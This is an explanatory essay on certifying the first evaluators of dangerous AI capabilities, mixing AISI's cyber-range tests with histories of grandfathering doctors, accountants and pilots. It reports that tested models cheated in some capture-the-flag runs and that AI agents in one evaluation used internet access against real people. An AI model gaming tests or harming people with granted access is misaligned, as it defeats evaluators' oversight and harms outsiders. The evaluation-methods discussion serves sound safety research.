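# Where the first qualified evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities come from

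## What evaluators of dangerous capabilities do, and why the first ones are hard to certify

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm, such as developing weapons or attacking computer systems. AI companies run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Some also let outsiders test the models, including government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and private organisations such as Apollo Research. Companies use the results when deciding whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Governments use them to find out what new models will let people do.

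The occupation is young. AISI has been building its team only since November 2023, and *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has yet set up the criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators. Few people have experience in the work, yet lawmakers have already begun to write qualified evaluators into statutes. So somebody has to identify the first competent evaluators before anyone holds a credential that would qualify them to do so.

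### One evaluation from start to finish

Computer security is the easiest example to follow. In April 2026, AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which describes its tests of that model, made by Anthropic.

Evaluators start with a threat. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a capability dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on some credible path to harm. Under this definition, the danger depends on whether the model's help, added to the money, training and equipment an attacker already has, is enough to cause the harm. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for someone who has no centrifuges. In AISI's example, the attacker already has a foothold in a small company's network and wants control of all of it, and the constraint is the long run of skilled work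 needed to get there.

Because AISI could not let a model attack a real company, it built what it calls a cyber range, a simulated network that experts fill with machines, services and weaknesses, arranged so that one break-in leads to the next. The range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours to complete. Simpler tests already existed, such as "capture-the-flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find a string of text hidden in a target system. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each puzzle tests one skill in isolation, while a real attack chains dozens of skills together, which raises a worry about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure.

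The next task is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do so that a test does not understate its ability. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in the institute's first year, lists its methods: rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, giving it extra training, getting round its safeguards, and "scaffolding", or building software around the model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The computing budget also matters. AISI allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and the model's performance was still rising at that limit. For *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), researchers raised token budgets to between ten and a thousand times the published defaults, and scores on several benchmarks kept rising, so a failed run may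 only mean that the model ran out of budget.

Outside evaluators are further limited because they can often query a model but not see its internals, and because they get little time with it. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model. Both limits make tests more likely to miss a dangerous capability that the model has (a false negative). Evaluators also overstate what a model can do when they tune their setup on the same tasks they later use for the test, so AISI keeps the two sets of tasks separate.

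Red-teaming requires much the same skills. It means testing a system by looking for ways to misuse it or make it fail, as an adversary would. Apollo Research's *A Starter Guide For Evals* says that a red-teamer tries to show that a capability exists at all, whereas a benchmark estimates how often a behaviour occurs on a fixed set of tasks. AISI gives its expert red-teamers either a defined scenario or an open goal, such as making a lot of money, and they see how far they can get with the model's help.

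Evaluators grade The Last Ones by counting the steps a model completes. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Someone also has to check that a success is genuine. AISI looked for cheating by five models in capture-the-flag tests and found it in all five, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Open-ended answers are harder to grade. For these, AISI has experts write a marking scheme, has another model apply it, and compares that model's marks with human experts' marks.

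Human experts are not always a reliable standard, though. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites a case in which three certified psychiatrists rated the safety of language models on mental health. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes this more to a vague construct than to bad psychiatrists, which seems fair, but their certification evidently did not give them a shared understanding of "safe".

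The evaluator has to infer a risk from the score. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access. AISI did not extend that conclusion to well-defended networks, because its range had no defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. It was just as careful in interpreting the model's failure to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the result showed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

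In biology the inference takes more steps, and evaluators often use an uplift study, an experiment that compares how well people perform a task with and without a model's help. (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids *uplift* as a main label, partly because the word presumes that the model helps.) CSIS describes two such studies. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a laboratory trial with 153 participants, researchers found no significant effect of AI on completing a multi-stage task. The results are compatible because writing a protocol is different from carrying it out, but an evaluator who had seen only the first study could easily have overestimated how much AI helps people do the laboratory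 work.

The last step is the report, and AISI drafts much of it before testing the model. It fixes the background, the scoring and the general form of the claims it expects to make, which leaves less room for improvising under a release deadline. The published account of Mythos Preview includes the number of attempts, the token budget and the defences missing from the test, along with security advice for companies. Other details have to be left out, because a full account of how to remove a model's safeguards would help attackers.

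By December 2026, newer models could solve a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This result needs the same caution as the earlier ones, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes. The National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on AISI's ranges, nonetheless told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

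Running such a test safely also takes skill. In August 2026 AISI reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had used their internet access to act against real people. AISI had granted the access so that the agents would have an attacker's usual tools. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its work around the start of October, after tightening internet controls and starting to monitor runs live.

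A person can be good at one of these jobs and poor at the next, so it helps to keep the skills apart.

| Step | Skill | What a competent person can do |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the threat | Threat modelling | Say who could cause which harm, and what stops them now |
| Designing the task | Task design | Build a safe substitute that still measures the right ability |
| Eliciting the ability | Elicitation | Get the model's best performance, and notice when a failure comes from the setup |
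| Grading | Grading | Tell a genuine success from a partial or rule-breaking one |
| Inferring the risk | Risk inference | Judge how far a result carries over to real attackers and targets |
| Reporting | Reporting | State results and limits clearly without handing out dangerous detail |
| All of them | Containment | Keep the test from harming anyone outside it |

### Kinds of credential

A credential is any formal sign that a person or organisation is competent. The word covers several quite different things.

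- A certificate attests that a person has met some body's standard, usually by passing an examination, and others may normally go on working without one. Privacy professionals have such a certificate and renew it every two years.
- A licence is legal permission to do a kind of work. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make large AI developers undergo assessment by organisations that hold one.
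- Registration puts a name on an official list, sometimes with no test of skill at all. California will require it of AI auditors by 2029.
- Designation is a government's act of naming an organisation as fit for a particular role. California has created one for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that a government designates or licenses to assess AI systems.
- Accreditation is formal recognition that an organisation is fit to do a kind of work or to certify others. The American nonprofit ABET accredits engineering degree programmes in this way.

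### The regress

Suppose that a certificate for evaluators existed. Somebody would have to set the examination and mark it, and presumably that person ought to be qualified. Written out, the difficulty looks like this:

1. A person is qualified only if a qualified examiner has passed them.
2. Nobody can act as a qualified examiner before becoming qualified.
3. The profession had a beginning, before which nobody in it was qualified.

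It follows that the first examiners were not qualified. Neither, then, was anyone they passed, or anyone whom those people passed, and so on down to the present. (Premise 2 is there to stop the founders from simply passing one another.)

This argument would also imply that there are no competent surgeons, since surgery had a beginning too. The problem is that "qualified" can mean either that someone holds a credential or that they can do the work.

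If "qualified" means holding a credential, a government can make premise 1 false by having an agency name the first examiners by decree, which starts the chain. This settles the legal question but doesn't show whether the examiners are competent, and the agency's staff would still have to judge that somehow.

If it means being able to do the work, premise 1 rests on a confusion between competence and the evidence for it. People can be good at something before anyone examines them. An examination is one way to show that they are, but other evidence will do if it exists. For example, wins and losses against rated players show who plays chess well, so no certified examiner is needed.

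Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, acknowledge that such clean measures are rare, and that researchers who study experts in the field mostly identify them by asking their peers. But they also require evidence that the peers' consensus tracks objective success. Firefighters' opinions of their captains, for example, are worth something because they are based partly on how far the fire spread.

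The regress partly returns at the next level, because somebody has to choose the outcomes and prepare the cases. Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency tests, in which a practitioner handles a case whose correct answer is known to the tester but not to the practitioner, and somebody has to establish those answers. They also warn that applying a method properly does not show that the method supports the conclusion. But checking a result is often much easier than producing it, and the regress ends wherever there is an outcome that someone less skilled than the practitioner can check. For example, a clerk can confirm that a model retrieved the hidden string, even if the clerk could never have got it to do so.

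### Which evaluation skills experience can teach

Kahneman and Klein had opposite experiences of expert judgment. Klein had studied fire commanders whose snap decisions were usually sound. Kahneman, as a young army psychologist, had interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments were close to worthless, but he still felt certain after learning this.

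Kahneman and Klein agreed that real intuitive skill requires two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues reliably predict what happens next, and people must be able to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. People's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold. Nursing in neonatal intensive care meets both, and some nurses could spot a dangerous infection before blood tests detected it, though at first they could not explain how. Long-range political forecasting does not, and Kahneman and Klein cite research in which forecasters did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decision making appears only under conditions that can be specified.

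Elicitation comes closest to meeting them. An evaluator changes a prompt or a tool, runs the model again, and soon sees whether the model got further. Apollo Research says its staff develop a "feeling for the model" this way, which they find hard to formalise or transfer to less experienced colleagues. This is tacit knowledge, which people can use and pass on in practice but cannot fully write down.

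However, evaluators get clear feedback only when an attempt succeeds, which shows that the model can do the task. When every attempt fails, they can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or they missed a way to elicit it, yet a release may depend on the conclusion that the model can't do the task. They learn that they were wrong only if somebody later gets more out of the same model. New models also arrive every few months, so some of the intuition evaluators have built up probably becomes outdated.

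Feedback on grading varies in a similar way. It is excellent when the task is to find a hidden string, but graders who apply a marking scheme to open-ended answers may only be learning to agree with one another.

Task designers get slower feedback, and it covers only part of their work. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected Zero Energy to hold out "for a lot longer", so the designers learned fairly quickly that they had misjudged its difficulty. But a model's score on the range can't show whether the range resembles a real company's network. In *When AI leaves the lab*, UK officials who are trying out frontier models in the government's own cyber defence warn that synthetic tests give a limited understanding of real use. Feedback on containment is worse, because evaluators can't tell a well-run test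 from a lucky one until something escapes.

A judgement that a model could enable a catastrophe seldom meets either condition. There are very few catastrophes to learn from. And if a company adds safeguards after an evaluator warns that a model is dangerous, and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the warning was right. An evaluator could make such judgements for a whole career without being contradicted, and become steadily more confident without getting any better. Threat modelling has the same weakness, since it relies on guesses about what a few secretive people would do.

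One reasonable reply is that Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, whereas an evaluator can reason slowly and on paper. The two also hold that simple statistical formulas tend to beat experts in irregular environments, but a formula needs a reliable measure of the outcome and a stock of similar cases, and catastrophes supply neither. A more promising reply is to split the large judgement into smaller ones that can be tested. For example, researchers can run a trial to see whether people who write better protocols also do better in the laboratory. They cannot test the final link, from laboratory skill to an actual attack. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability, and that established ones cannot give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks. An examiner grading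 candidates on such questions would have no known correct answers to compare theirs with.

So the regress is mostly solvable for elicitation and for some grading, but it remains a problem for threat modelling and risk inference, where an examiner has little to go on except other people's opinions. A single certificate covering all of these skills would hide that difference. Kahneman and Klein call it "fractionated expertise" when professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others, and they consider this normal. Auditors, for instance, may be reliable on accounts receivable and much weaker on signs of fraud. If an evaluator is very good at getting models to break into networks, people will tend to trust their judgement about catastrophic risk as well. Kalkar and colleagues want designation to cover defined categories of work, so that an organisation qualified to assess classroom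 tutors isn't automatically qualified to assess cyber capabilities. The same argument seems to apply to separate skills within one category.

New professions have found their first practitioners in three main ways. Grandfathering gives a new credential to people already doing the work without requiring everything that later entrants must meet, so it treats time in the job as evidence of skill. Adjacent-field substitution recruits people from existing occupations with partly overlapping skills, such as security testers or biologists. Apprenticeship has newcomers work beside someone experienced, which is a good way to pass on tacit knowledge if that person has learned the right things.

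## Certifying the people already doing the work

Grandfathering is usually the quickest way to give a profession its first credentialed members, since they are already at work. A medical law that West Virginia passed in March 1882 shows the usual steps. It made practising medicine in the state without a certificate from the State Board of Health a crime. A doctor could get a certificate with a diploma from a reputable medical college or by passing the board's examination. For established doctors who had neither, there was a grandfather clause, whose text appears in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). It worked like this:

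1. The legislature set a cut-off date, 8 March 1881. Practice after that date did not count, so nobody could qualify by waiting.
2. It defined prior practice as ten continuous years of practising medicine in West Virginia. Doctors swore to their years in an affidavit, and the board had to accept it unless it found the affidavit to be false.
3. It waived both the diploma and the examination. Other grandfather clauses waive only one requirement, or offer incumbents an easier examination.
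4. The route closed by itself, because the group of people with ten years before the cut-off could only shrink. Many later laws set a deadline for applying instead.
5. The result was a mixed profession, in which grandfathered doctors worked alongside graduates and people who had passed the examination, all with the same right to practise.

No one ever checked whether the grandfathered doctor was competent. The legislature accepted ten years of practice as evidence of skill, or perhaps just thought it unfair to put an old doctor out of work.

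Dent, a physician in Newburg, had started practising in 1876, so he had only six years' experience when the law passed. He had a diploma from the American Medical Eclectic College of Cincinnati, but the board decided the college was not reputable. A jury convicted him of practising without a certificate, and the court fined him $50. He appealed, arguing that the state had taken away his established practice and the value of his books and instruments without due process of law.

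The Supreme Court ruled against him in January 1889. Justice Field, writing for the Court, accepted that the right to continue in a profession is often very valuable. But few patients can judge a doctor's learning and skill, so they have to rely on the licence. A state may therefore set conditions, as long as these are relevant to the profession and people can meet them by reasonable study. This means a legislature can exclude some people who already earn their living from the work. The grandfather clause fits poorly with Field's argument, though, because patients who can't judge skill themselves get little help from a licence that rests on a sworn number of years.

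### What counts as prior practice

A ten-year rule would exclude nearly everyone who now tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, because the occupation is young. The first American laws on accountants were much less strict. New York created the title "certified public accountant" (CPA) on 17 April 1896, in a law printed in Banking Law Journal's *Certified public accountants. (C.P.A.)* (1896). The regents of the state university, who were in charge of the certificates, could waive the examination for people who had practised in the state on their own account for more than a year and who applied for the waiver within a year of the law's passage.

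Other states copied the idea with their own terms, which Scott (1910), in *Certified Public Accountants*, set side by side. Some of them were:

| State | Who could skip the examination | Time to apply |
|---|---|---|
| Maryland | Anyone practising there as a public accountant when the law passed | One year |
| Georgia | Public accountants with three years' practice | Three months |
| Missouri | Public accountants with three years' practice, or employees of a reputable firm with five | Six months |
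| Louisiana | Public accountants with more than three years' practice, or employed accountants and bookkeepers with five | 90 days |
| Montana | Accountants with three years' practice whom the board personally knew to be competent | 180 days |
| Nebraska | Members of the state association of public accountants | None listed |
| Washington | Residents of the state for more than a year | One year |

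If Scott's summary of the Washington clause is complete, applicants there did not need any accounting experience. Louisiana's clause counted bookkeeping as prior practice. The Banking Law Journal had argued that bookkeepers mostly post items and add up figures, whereas public accountants investigate the affairs of railroads and bankrupt estates. If that is right, five years of bookkeeping is poor evidence that someone can investigate. Montana relied on the board members' own knowledge of the applicant. This may work well in a small profession where people have all seen each other's work, but it also makes it easy to favour friends.

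A single word in the definition can decide whose experience qualifies. In 1947 New York briefly let people aged 40 or over become CPAs without the usual education and examination if they had fifteen years' experience in the "intensive application of accountancy principles and auditing procedures". The state's education commissioner rejected an applicant named Lees for lacking fifteen years of *public* accounting. The New York Appellate Division held in *In re Lees* that the commissioner had no power to add this requirement, and that Lees was entitled to a review under the legislature's wording.

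A clause for AI evaluators would invite the same disputes. "Three years of AI evaluation" could describe someone who only graded answers and never designed a task or tried to elicit a hidden ability. It could also describe someone who measured how well models write marketing copy. Because these jobs require such different skills, a clause that counts years would need to specify which work qualifies.

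### When time in the job is good evidence

The waivers for the first pilots look more generous than West Virginia's because they required no fixed period of practice, but they were probably better justified.

On 1 January 1910 the Aéro-Club de France awarded its first sixteen aeroplane licences without any examination, according to IRSEM (2025), a French defence research institute. The club numbered them alphabetically, so Louis Blériot got number 1 and Wilbur Wright number 16. Later applicants had to pass tests in taking off, landing and handling the aircraft. In Britain the Royal Aero Club gave its first four certificates to established pilots before it had agreed on a test, according to *1910 Aviators Certificates* from Grace's Guide. In 1911 the Aero Club of America licensed five established aviators, also in alphabetical order, and then required everyone else to take a flight test, according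 to Linda Hall Library's *First Pilot's License*.

These groups were tiny, and the clubs had good evidence about them. The French club had been running competitions for years, and its officials had certified flights such as Henri Farman's closed circuit of a kilometre in January 1908. Flying also gives the quick, unambiguous feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for real skill, because a failed landing is immediately obvious to the pilot and to anyone watching. The British test for later applicants required little that the founders had not already done in public. It consisted of three flights of three miles each. At the end of each flight, the pilot had to stop the engine in the air and land within 150 yards of a chosen spot, a distance an official could check with a tape measure.

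The Royal Aero Club's rules still left plenty of room for favouritism. The committee could waive any requirement in special cases. It could also refuse or withdraw a certificate without giving reasons, and its decisions were final.

A year of running an accounting practice is weaker evidence. It shows that clients paid, but an accountant who misses a fraud may never hear about it. Nineteenth-century doctors had a similar problem, since many patients recover and some die whatever the doctor does. Ten years of practice could teach a doctor a lot about patients without showing which treatments worked. So the length of practice a law requires is fairly weak evidence of skill on its own. It matters more whether bad practitioners would have discovered their mistakes, or lost their clients, within that time.

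By 1927 American aviation had grown too large for anyone to pick out the competent pilots by reputation, and the federal government turned to licensing. The FAA's *William P. MacCracken, Jr* describes the first regulations, which MacCracken issued on 31 December 1926 as head of the Commerce Department's new Aeronautics Branch. Pilots covered by the rules had until 1 March, later extended to 1 May, to apply for a licence. Those who applied in time could keep flying as before until 1 July while the branch processed their applications, and those who did not apply risked a $500 fine.

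This was a grace period that let incumbents keep working without giving them the credential. The branch considered at least one real waiver. FAA's *The First U.S. Federal Pilot License* recounts that MacCracken offered Orville Wright the first licence and promised to waive the fee and the examination. Wright declined, partly because he no longer flew, and MacCracken took licence number 1 himself. The offer to waive the examination suggests that ordinary applicants had to take it.

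Licensing everyone took time. *Rules of the road* (Parks, 2015) reports that by the end of 1927 the department had licensed 1,572 pilots and another 2,573 had applied. Some of the applicants must have been newcomers, but the numbers suggest that a grace period of a few months is short when examiners are scarce.

### Waiving the training but keeping the examination

Doctors in the United States were working in emergency medicine well before it became a specialty. Hospitals began to set up full-time emergency services in the 1960s, according to the American Board of Emergency Medicine. The first residency (a specialist's period of supervised hospital training) opened in Cincinnati in 1970. *Emergency Medicine History and Expansion into the Future* also reports that in 1977 the American Board of Medical Specialties, which decides which specialties to recognise, voted 100 to 5 against recognising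 emergency medicine. Two years later it approved emergency medicine as the 23rd specialty.

In 1979 the first residency programme in emergency medicine was only nine years old, so few of the doctors already running emergency departments could have completed a residency in the field. ABEM therefore offered a "practice track" from that year. Applicants needed at least 60 months of practising or teaching emergency medicine and at least 7,000 hours of practice. The hours requirement, about 27 hours a week over five years, excluded doctors who had only covered an occasional night shift.

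The practice track let these doctors substitute experience for the residency, but they still had to take the examination. *Declining Performance on the Qualifying Examination*, a study of attempts at ABEM's written examination since 1980, includes applicants from both routes. The examination seems a clear improvement on West Virginia's affidavit because it gave the board some evidence of knowledge that did not depend on the doctor's own account. The quality of that evidence depended on the examination, which ABEM had to build from scratch.

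Several countries have since faced the same shortage. In Greece, doctors who qualify in another specialty and then work for three years in a public hospital's emergency department can sit the national examination, according to *The state of emergency medicine in Greece*. The alternative is a two-year fellowship, which only 13 physicians had completed. Brazil held its first specialist examination in 2017, and doctors who had practised emergency medicine for years could be certified by passing it. *Emergency medicine in Brazil* reports that 192 doctors had been certified by December 2020. Ecuador was more lenient and grandfathered doctors after five consecutive years in emergency departments. Those doctors remained a minority of its roughly 300 emergency physicians, according to *Emergency Medicine Challenges in Ecuador*, and the government ended the route in 2000.

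### Closing the route

Any cutoff will exclude some people who just missed it. ABEM closed the practice track in 1988, and from then on doctors needed a residency to be certified, however many hours they had worked. In 1990 the physician Gregory Daniel and others sued. *Daniel v. American Bd. of Emergency Medicine* (U.S. District Court, 2002) lists hospitals as well as the board among the defendants. The plaintiffs claimed that the closure broke antitrust law by keeping experienced doctors out and so limiting competition for certified posts.

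The case lasted fifteen years. In 1994 the plaintiffs asked the U.S. District Court to treat it as a class action, and in 2000 the defendants moved to dismiss the amended complaint. In October 2005 a federal appeals court held that the doctors lacked standing, meaning they were not the right people to bring the claim (*Emergency Medicine Physicians Lack Standing to Bring Antitrust Action Against Physician-Certification Organization*, 2005). The board won, but the decision did not settle whether closing the route had been anticompetitive.

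The worry persists. In a later filing about another medical board, the U.S. Department of Justice cited *Daniel* as an example of a court applying antitrust law to a professional organisation. It also quoted the Supreme Court's warning that when practitioners regulate their own market, ethical standards can blend with private motives in ways that even they find hard to notice. Board members may sincerely believe they are only protecting patients when they are also protecting their own pay.

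Closing a route can also take decades. Under ABEM's *Board Eligibility* rules, doctors with practice-track applications still open on 1 January 2015 stayed eligible until the end of 2019, 31 years after the route had closed to new applicants. A board also can't stop a rival body from opening a similar route. The American Board of Physician Specialties (ABPS) offers certification to doctors who have completed a primary-care residency and then worked full-time in emergency medicine for five years and at least 7,000 hours. Its *Eligibility Requirements for Emergency Medicine Board Certification* lists this option beside the ordinary residency route.

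New York had trouble keeping its special route to certification for experienced accountants closed. The 1896 law gave incumbents until April 1897 to apply, but by 1910 Scott listed the deadline as 1 September 1901, so the legislature had evidently extended it. The route that Lees tried to use opened in 1947, and the legislature repealed it in March 1948. The current New York Education Law's *Requirements for a license as a certified public accountant* still allows the state to accept fifteen years' practice in place of some of the usual requirements. Any cutoff will exclude some experienced people who think it unfair, some of them with good reason.

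### How long a mixed profession lasts

Even a route that closes on time affects a profession's membership for decades. Suppose, for illustration, that a profession starts with 500 grandfathered members. Each January 50 trained entrants join, and by each December 5% of each group has left.

After *t* years, the two groups are:

- grandfathered members: 500 × 0.95^t
- trained members: 50 × (0.95 + 0.95^2 + … + 0.95^t), which equals 950 × (1 − 0.95^t)

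After ten years, about 59.9% of the grandfathered members remain (0.95^10 ≈ 0.599). The profession then has 299 grandfathered members and 381 trained ones, so about 44% are still grandfathered. Trained members become the majority only in the ninth year, and after twenty years the grandfathered share is still 23%.

More generally, if *G* is the number of founders, *E* the number of trained entrants a year and *r* the fraction of members who stay each year, then:

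grandfathered share = G × r^t ÷ [G × r^t + E × r × (1 − r^t) ÷ (1 − r)]

The grandfathered share after ten years depends heavily on how fast training gets going. With 100 entrants a year, it falls to 28%. If the schools take five years to open and then produce 50 entrants a year, it is 58%. A new profession is likely to be closer to the second case, because somebody has to set up the training first.

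In accountancy, the share of people certified by waiver, without an examination, varied widely. Seven of the first nine states to pass CPA laws issued 644 certificates between 1896 and 1905. Webster says in *Some Early Accountancy Examiners* that most of these were granted by waiver, and considers this proper. Kentucky passed its law in 1916 and issued 182 certificates over the next twenty years, of which the Kentucky Society of CPAs counts 137 by examination and only 15, or about 8%, by waiver. The other 30 went to people with certificates from elsewhere, some of whom may never have sat an examination either. Illinois, for example, accepted CPAs from other states without examining them, so a waiver in one state could in principle lead to a certificate in another.

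Headcounts probably understate the founders' influence, because founders tend to become the examiners and teachers. New York's law required all examiners after 1897 to be CPAs, when few people could yet have become one by examination. Frank Broaker, the subject of Journal of Accountancy's *First CPA Comes Home* (1998), helped bring about the law, held certificate number 1 and sat on the first board of examiners. The regress argument depends on the premise that founders cannot qualify one another, but New York's legislature imposed no such restriction. This worked legally, but if the founders had shared a mistaken idea of good accounting, they could easily have passed it on.

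### What grandfathering does to pay and quality

The best evidence on the effects of grandfathering concerns pay. In *Analyzing the Influence of Occupational Licensing Duration and Grandfathering*, Han and Kleiner give what they describe as some of the first estimates of the "economic rents" from grandfathering, meaning pay above what it would take to keep people in the job. They studied fifteen occupations that every US state licenses, over 75 years. They found that licensing raised the wages of grandfathered workers by almost 5%. Wages also tended to be higher the longer a licensing law had been in force, and people worked more hours, though somewhat fewer took part in the labour market. The results differed between occupations.

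The 5% wage gain could arise because the law keeps competitors out, or because customers trust licensed workers more and pay extra for the reassurance. Wage data alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations or to tell whether the public got better or worse service. Still, the gain looks more like a rent for grandfathered workers, who didn't have to learn anything new to get it, than for other licensed workers.

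Evidence on quality is much thinner. One possible comparison is in emergency medicine, where doctors from the practice track and from residencies sat the same examination, but a gap in their scores would be hard to interpret. A doctor who left medical school twenty years ago might do worse on written questions and still be better at spotting which patient in a crowded waiting room is about to collapse. Comparing patients' outcomes would be more informative, but the comparison would have to account for differences in the doctors' ages and in the hospitals that employed them.

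Formal training doesn't guarantee good results on the examination either. The pass rate has apparently been falling in recent years, and *Declining Performance on the Qualifying Examination* looks at attempts between 2016 and 2024 to find out why. Nearly all the candidates must have come through residencies by then, so the old practice track can't explain much of the decline.

### Protecting incumbents or keeping the service going

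Critics say that grandfathering protects incumbents. People who lobby for a credential tend to be in the occupation already, and they have an interest in strict rules that apply only to others. Han and Kleiner describe states exempting existing workers while "ratcheting up" the requirements for new ones. New York's accountants fit the pattern. The American Association of Public Accountants made legal recognition its main project in 1895 and 1896, according to Roberts in *American Accountancy, An Overview, 1875-1900*, and its members in the state could then ask for the title without an examination.

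Defenders of grandfathering reply that the service would stop without it. There was no supply of trained accountants to take over. Roberts mentions that seven students completed the course in 1893 at a New York School of Accounts, which the association had helped to found. The school had closed by the end of 1894. City directories for New York, Philadelphia and Chicago listed 332 public accountants in 1899, almost none of whom could have had formal training.

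However, the reply doesn't work for New York, because the 1896 law only restricted the title. Accountants without a certificate could keep working, so companies would still have had their books examined even if the regents had never waived anything. At most, the state would have had few CPAs for some years and few people eligible to examine new ones. The reply doesn't work for Brazil either. *Emergency medicine in Brazil* says it is not feasible to staff every emergency department there with formally trained specialists. Doctors without the specialist certificate fill most of those posts, and the departments stay open.

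The reply is much stronger when the law bans uncredentialed people from working, as in West Virginia. Even there, its strength depends on how fast the board could have examined everyone. If the board could have tested every established doctor within a few months, keeping patients in care did not require a permanent exemption.

The 1927 pilot rules suggest that the need for continuity justifies letting incumbents keep working for a while, but does not by itself justify giving them a permanent credential with no examination. For that, one also has to believe that they are competent. There was excellent evidence of competence for Blériot and the Wrights, and some for a person with a year's accounting practice in 1896. An argument based on fairness to people who have built a career, such as Dent's, supports compensation or a generous deadline at least as well as it supports telling the public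 that these people have the necessary skill.

Incumbents can also gain when a route closes. After 1988, doctors who had come in through ABEM's practice track could stay certified, while others with the same number of hours could no longer get a certificate. But the earlier group did have to keep up to date, through ABEM's continuous certification programme (ABEM, 2025). The U.S. Supreme Court had left room for this sort of requirement in 1889, when Field wrote that states might impose further conditions on physicians as medicine advanced. Continuing requirements make a generous founding route easier to defend, because the founders' certification doesn't rest only on their early experience for the rest of their careers. AI evaluators would need something similar, probably with more frequent checks, since new models arrive so quickly.

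If a law required certified evaluators to test every frontier AI model before release, and nobody held the certificate yet, either testing or releases would stop. A grace period would avoid this by letting current evaluators work uncertified, as long as they had to pass an examination at the end of it. That could work for elicitation. But examiners have no answer key for judging the risk of a catastrophe, so lawmakers would have to keep extending the grace period or accept years in the job as proof of competence, even though experience is the weakest evidence of competence in this part of the work.

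## Borrowing experts from adjacent fields

Grandfathering works only when some people already do the work. In early 1942 nobody had protected workers at a nuclear reactor, because no reactor existed, and in 1958 nobody had flown in space. Both times the US government borrowed experts from adjacent fields. Surgeons moved from open to keyhole surgery in much the same way around 1990. Researchers counted the injuries that followed, so surgery provides the best measure of the harm that results when experts' existing skills are a poor match for the new work.

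### Matching tasks to occupations

Choosing whom to recruit is a matching problem. An employer could work through it like this:

1. Break the new job into tasks.
2. For each task, look for an occupation whose members already do it under similar conditions.
3. List the tasks that nobody does yet. Somebody will have to invent methods for these before anyone can teach them.
4. Find the critical task, meaning the one that does the most damage when a person gets it wrong.

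The critical task needs separate attention because a candidate with higher average ability can still be less likely to complete the whole job. Suppose a job has six tasks, and failing any one of them ruins the result. A distinguished expert from a neighbouring field succeeds 95% of the time on each of five tasks but only 30% of the time on the unfamiliar sixth. A less impressive candidate succeeds 80% of the time on each task. The expert has the higher average, 84% against 80%. But if failures are independent, the expert completes the whole job in 23% of attempts (0.95^5 × 0.3) and the other candidate in 26% (0.8^6).

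The same arithmetic shows that conversion training, which teaches recruits what their old job did not, should concentrate on the sixth task. If training raises the expert's success at that task to 80%, the expert completes the whole job 62% of the time. More practice at only the other five could raise the completion rate to 30% at most. An employer can also divide the tasks among people from different fields, so that nobody has to be good at all of them.

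Training also has to deal with habits that worked in the old job but cause errors in the new one. These habits are harder to spot than missing knowledge, because the recruit feels competent.

### Physicists and hospital specialists in radiation protection

The Manhattan Project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago built the world's first nuclear reactor. Its director, Arthur Compton, recalled that the physicists themselves had asked for protection. They knew what had happened to early experimenters with radioactive materials, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Effects of Radiation* (2014).

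Before 1942, few people had spent even half their working time on radiation protection, according to *The Origins of the Health Physics Society* (Kathren and Tarr, 1974). That year the laboratory brought together eight people to work on it. Their leader, Ernest Wollan, had studied cosmic rays and worked at the Chicago Tumor Institute, according to the Nuclear Museum. Herbert Parker was a prominent medical physicist from Seattle. The group called the work "health physics", a name that disguised the programme's purpose, as the National Park Service's *Health Physics* explains.

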